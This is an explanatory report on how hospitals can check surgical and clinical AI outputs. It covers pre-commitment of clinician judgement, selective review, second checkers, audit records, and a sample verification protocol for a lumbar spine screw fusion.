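The time surgeons need to record their own judgement first depends on how often the AI gives advice. Drawing a planned incision might take ten seconds, which is reasonable once or twice per operation. The London overlay redraws its outlines 24 times a second, so the surgeon can't record a judgement each time. The foot pedal is a practical compromise because it lets the surgeon identify the anatomy before turning on the display.

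When clinicians must enter their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, busy ones may enter anything to unlock it. They may also defend a poor first answer because they have committed to it. A trial could measure both problems by randomly choosing whether clinicians see the AI's advice before or after they decide, and by including some wrong advice.

### Should people check only the doubtful cases?

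In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) suggest that people should verify every output when hospitals first adopt general medical AI. Once evaluators can predict how the AI will do on individual cases, staff would accept the predicted successes, reject the predicted failures and review only the borderline cases. Sun and colleagues have not tested this proposal.

Software can mark doubtful AI outputs so that people review only those. Whether this catches more errors than reviewing every output depends on how much better people check when they have less to check. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The software marks 200 as doubtful, and these include 40 of the wrong ones. Nobody reviews the other ten wrong outputs because the software didn't mark them.

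| What people review | Share of reviewed errors they catch | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Only the 200 doubtful outputs | 40% | 16 | 34 |
| Only the 200 doubtful outputs | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Only the 200 doubtful outputs | 70% | 28 | 22 |

With these numbers, selective checking catches more errors than checking everything only if people catch more than half of the errors they review. This seems achievable, because they review a fifth as many outputs, and one in five is wrong instead of one in 20. Selective checking also saves a lot of time, even if it only catches the same number of errors. However, nobody reviews the ten confident errors, which could be the most dangerous ones.

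A related idea is to hide AI outputs that are likely to mislead clinicians. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians assessed 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. AI support raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias caused 45.5% of the remaining errors. The researchers estimated that hiding the most misleading outputs could reduce this bias by 41.7%. Per 1,000 assessments, AI support would cut errors from 128 to 36, and hiding those outputs would prevent about seven more. That would be useful, but it is a projection, and the study tested diagnosis rather than decisions made during treatment.

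It would also help if the AI gave a reason for abstaining. In *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, Mastari (2026) proposes separate labels for questions outside the tool's scope, too little evidence, and conflicting sources. A surgeon who sees "sources conflict" knows to read the sources, but a blank screen doesn't show why the AI abstained. Mastari heads a company that developed specifications for such systems, and no clinical data support the proposal.

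### More scrutiny where more is at stake

Confidence is only one way to decide what people should review. Leivaditis and colleagues would grade scrutiny mainly by the harm an error could do. Their Ethical Heart Team Framework has four steps:

1. The team asks whether the AI is valid for this patient and hospital.
2. It asks whether it knows enough about the AI's testing, uncertainty and failures to rely on the output.
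3. It considers whether bias could affect who gets treatment.
4. It compares the output with the full clinical picture and the patient's goals, then accepts, changes or rejects it.

A tool that does low-risk administrative work might need only routine monitoring, but a system that can take an irreversible action during surgery would need safety evidence from prospective studies, an immediate override and a way to rescue the patient.

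The framework is meant for outputs that may be accurate in general but unsuitable for a particular patient. Leivaditis and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of death after a heart transplant. The team would discuss the prediction but would not exclude the patient on that basis alone. This discussion requires a meeting, so it suits transplant decisions much better than decisions during an operation, for which the hospital would have to set the level of scrutiny in advance.

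Nobody has tested the framework on patients. A hospital could easily undermine it by putting a tool in too low a category because the tool is officially only "decision support". Leivaditis and colleagues anticipate this and argue that the category should depend on how much the tool actually influences decisions. If surgeons almost always follow an overlay, for example, the hospital should treat it as a system that makes recommendations.

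### When does a second checker help?

A second checker is an obvious safeguard for the riskiest outputs, but how much it helps depends on whether the two checkers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 60% of an AI's errors, roughly the rate at which surgeons accepted wrong incision lines in the Morais experiment. Out of 100 errors, 36 would get past both checkers if their mistakes were independent (60% of 60), but 60 would if they missed the same errors, as many as with one checker.

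Most pairs of checkers will fall somewhere between missing errors independently and missing exactly the same ones. If each checker misses a share m of errors, and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss the same error in a share m² + r × m × (1 − m) of cases.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 36 |
| 0.5 | 48 |
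| 1 (the same errors) | 60 |

Two surgeons with similar training who look at the same blurred image will probably miss many of the same errors. Similarly, even the combined outline of all 13 radiotherapy physicians in Essen kept most of the original error. The checks would be more independent if the second person judged before hearing the first person's answer, and preferably from different information, such as an X-ray from another angle.

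A second checker also creates more false alarms. In the Morais experiment, surgeons rejected about 23% of the correct suggestions. If either of two such surgeons could stop the operation, and their mistakes were independent, they would stop it for about 41% of the correct suggestions. Double-checking also takes up a second specialist's time, so hospitals would have to reserve it for a few critical steps.

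A machine can give a second opinion much more cheaply than a person can. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this, in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers again planted serious errors in the advice, this time for three of the cases. One group also saw a statement of ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

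This is the best evidence for any of the proposals, because the trial compared doctors with and without the check. But its design favoured the second opinion, because the researchers added the errors themselves and the other models had no particular reason to share them. If ChatGPT makes a real mistake because of something common in medical texts, the other models may make it too, and the traffic light would then be green. The trial also couldn't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy statement.

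In interventional radiology, AI can check the doctor's work. Interventional radiologists treat patients with needles and catheters that they guide by X-ray, ultrasound or CT, and they often can't see the target directly. *Human–AI Interaction in Interventional Radiology* (Mariotti, Cacioppa and colleagues, 2026) reviews tools that locate the tip of a needle relative to a tumour, warn when the needle leaves the planned path, or compare the destroyed tissue with the original tumour to check whether any tumour was left.

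These tools are meant to detect small errors of position and incomplete treatment, which a doctor may not notice in time. Most are still experimental. Mariotti and colleagues found no clinically validated system that can consistently confirm a needle tip's position to within a millimetre during routine procedures. They also warn that staff could start to ignore alerts if there are too many.

One of the studies they cite tested software that might serve as a second check. It searched scans for the arteries that feed liver tumours, so that doctors could block them. The software found 90.4% of 114 arteries, and 90.4% of its detections were correct, so it missed about 11 arteries and falsely identified about 11 others. The analysis usually took less than five minutes. But the software failed more often in complex cases and in patients who had already had the treatment. If doctors struggle with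 the same patients, their errors will overlap with the software's, and the second check will add less than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Recording the first decision, the AI's output and the final decision

A record can show whether the other checks work, though it can't stop an error as it happens. If the hospital later learns the right answer, three entries in the record are enough to show how the AI affected the decision.

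| First decision | AI output | Final decision | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The AI misled the clinician |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician caught the error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither corrected the other |

Without a record of the first decision, a hospital can't tell cases in the top row from those in the bottom row. The difference matters because better AI displays might prevent the top-row cases, but only another source of information would prevent the bottom-row ones.

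In one experiment in the gallbladder review, AI overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers about recorded operations, and reviewers judged 70% of the changes to be safer. So for every 100 answers, about 19 changes were judged safer and eight were not. A hospital would want to use such records to find and examine those eight.

Published proposals tend to require less than this. Leivaditis and colleagues want the team to document its reasons when it departs substantially from the AI's recommendation. The paediatric surgery paper recommends documenting a reason for accepting advice as well as for overriding it, which keeps acceptance from becoming the easier choice. Mastari would add a tamper-evident log, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changed an entry, the codes would no longer match.

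Software can save the AI's output automatically, so most of the extra time goes into entering the first decision and establishing the right answer afterwards. Establishing the right answer is the step most likely to be neglected. The natural time to begin it is the debriefing after surgery, but teams often skip the debriefing. Surgical Safety Technologies, a company that sells systems for monitoring operations, reports that a study of seven North American centres found that teams held a debriefing in only 62.3% of operations, compared with 98.4% for the time-out.

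### A checking protocol for one spine operation

Suppose a surgeon plans to join the two lowest vertebrae of the lower back, L4 and L5, with four screws. Each screw passes through a pedicle, a narrow bridge of bone beside the spinal canal. An AI proposes the four paths, and a navigation screen shows the drill's position on the scan. The smallest planned gap between a screw and a nerve is 3 mm.

The protocol below combines the proposals that seem most useful here. The times are assumptions.

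| Stage | What the team does | Added time | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | The surgeon draws four paths, then opens the AI's plan and compares them. The software saves both. | 5 min, outside theatre | **Judgement**, with indirect support from the intensive care simulation |
| Briefing | The surgeon states the tool's version and known limits. Everyone agrees that anyone may ask to switch it off. A nurse checks that it starts and tracks the pointer. | 1 min | **Some evidence** for the start-up check, from eight operations in London; **judgement** for the rest |
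| Time-out | The team confirms the patient, the vertebrae and the implant sizes, and that the plan on the screen is this patient's. | 30 s | **Mixed evidence** for checklists in general; **judgement** for the AI item |
| After registration | A second surgeon counts the vertebrae on a new X-ray before hearing the first surgeon's answer. The first surgeon touches a bony landmark that the registration did not use. | 2 min | **Arithmetic and geometry**, but no trial |
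| Hold point before each hole | The surgeon touches a landmark on that vertebra and compares the path on the screen with the one drawn the day before. If the landmark is off by more than 1.5 mm, nobody drills. | 30 s each, 2 min in total | **Geometry** for the landmark; **judgement** for the limit |
| After each hole | The surgeon feels the walls of the hole with a blunt probe before inserting the screw. | None, if already routine | **Judgement** and ordinary surgical practice |
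| Before closing | The team takes new images and checks all four screws while it can still replace one. | 3 min | **Direct measurement**, but no trial of its use as a check on AI |
| Debriefing | The team records the surgeon's plan, the AI's plan, the final screw positions and any failed check. | 1 min 30 s | **Judgement** |

The protocol adds about ten minutes in theatre. If the team has to drop some steps, it should keep the hold points and the final images, because these compare the plan with the patient's anatomy. The probe is also valuable because it doesn't depend on the registration, so it can reveal a misplaced hole even when the screen looks correct.

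The 1.5 mm limit is half the smallest planned gap, because the error at the target can be larger than the error at the landmark. For a plan with a 1 mm gap, the same rule would give a limit of 0.5 mm, which is probably too small to judge by touching bone with a pointer. The surgeon should not rely on navigation alone for that screw, and could expose more of the bone or take X-rays while drilling.

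If a landmark check fails, the team registers the patient again and repeats the check. If it fails again, the surgeon switches the navigation off and continues with X-ray guidance. The team should also repeat the check whenever someone bumps the tracking equipment or pulls hard on the spine, even if the next hold point is a few minutes away.

The hospital also needs a stopping rule. For research in which AI directly guides treatment, for example by sending screw paths to a robot, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for an easy override and written criteria for suspending the system. The hospital could, for example, suspend the tool after one confirmed injury, or if the landmark check fails twice in each of two operations within a month. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the hospital should set them before the first operation, when nobody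 yet depends on the tool.
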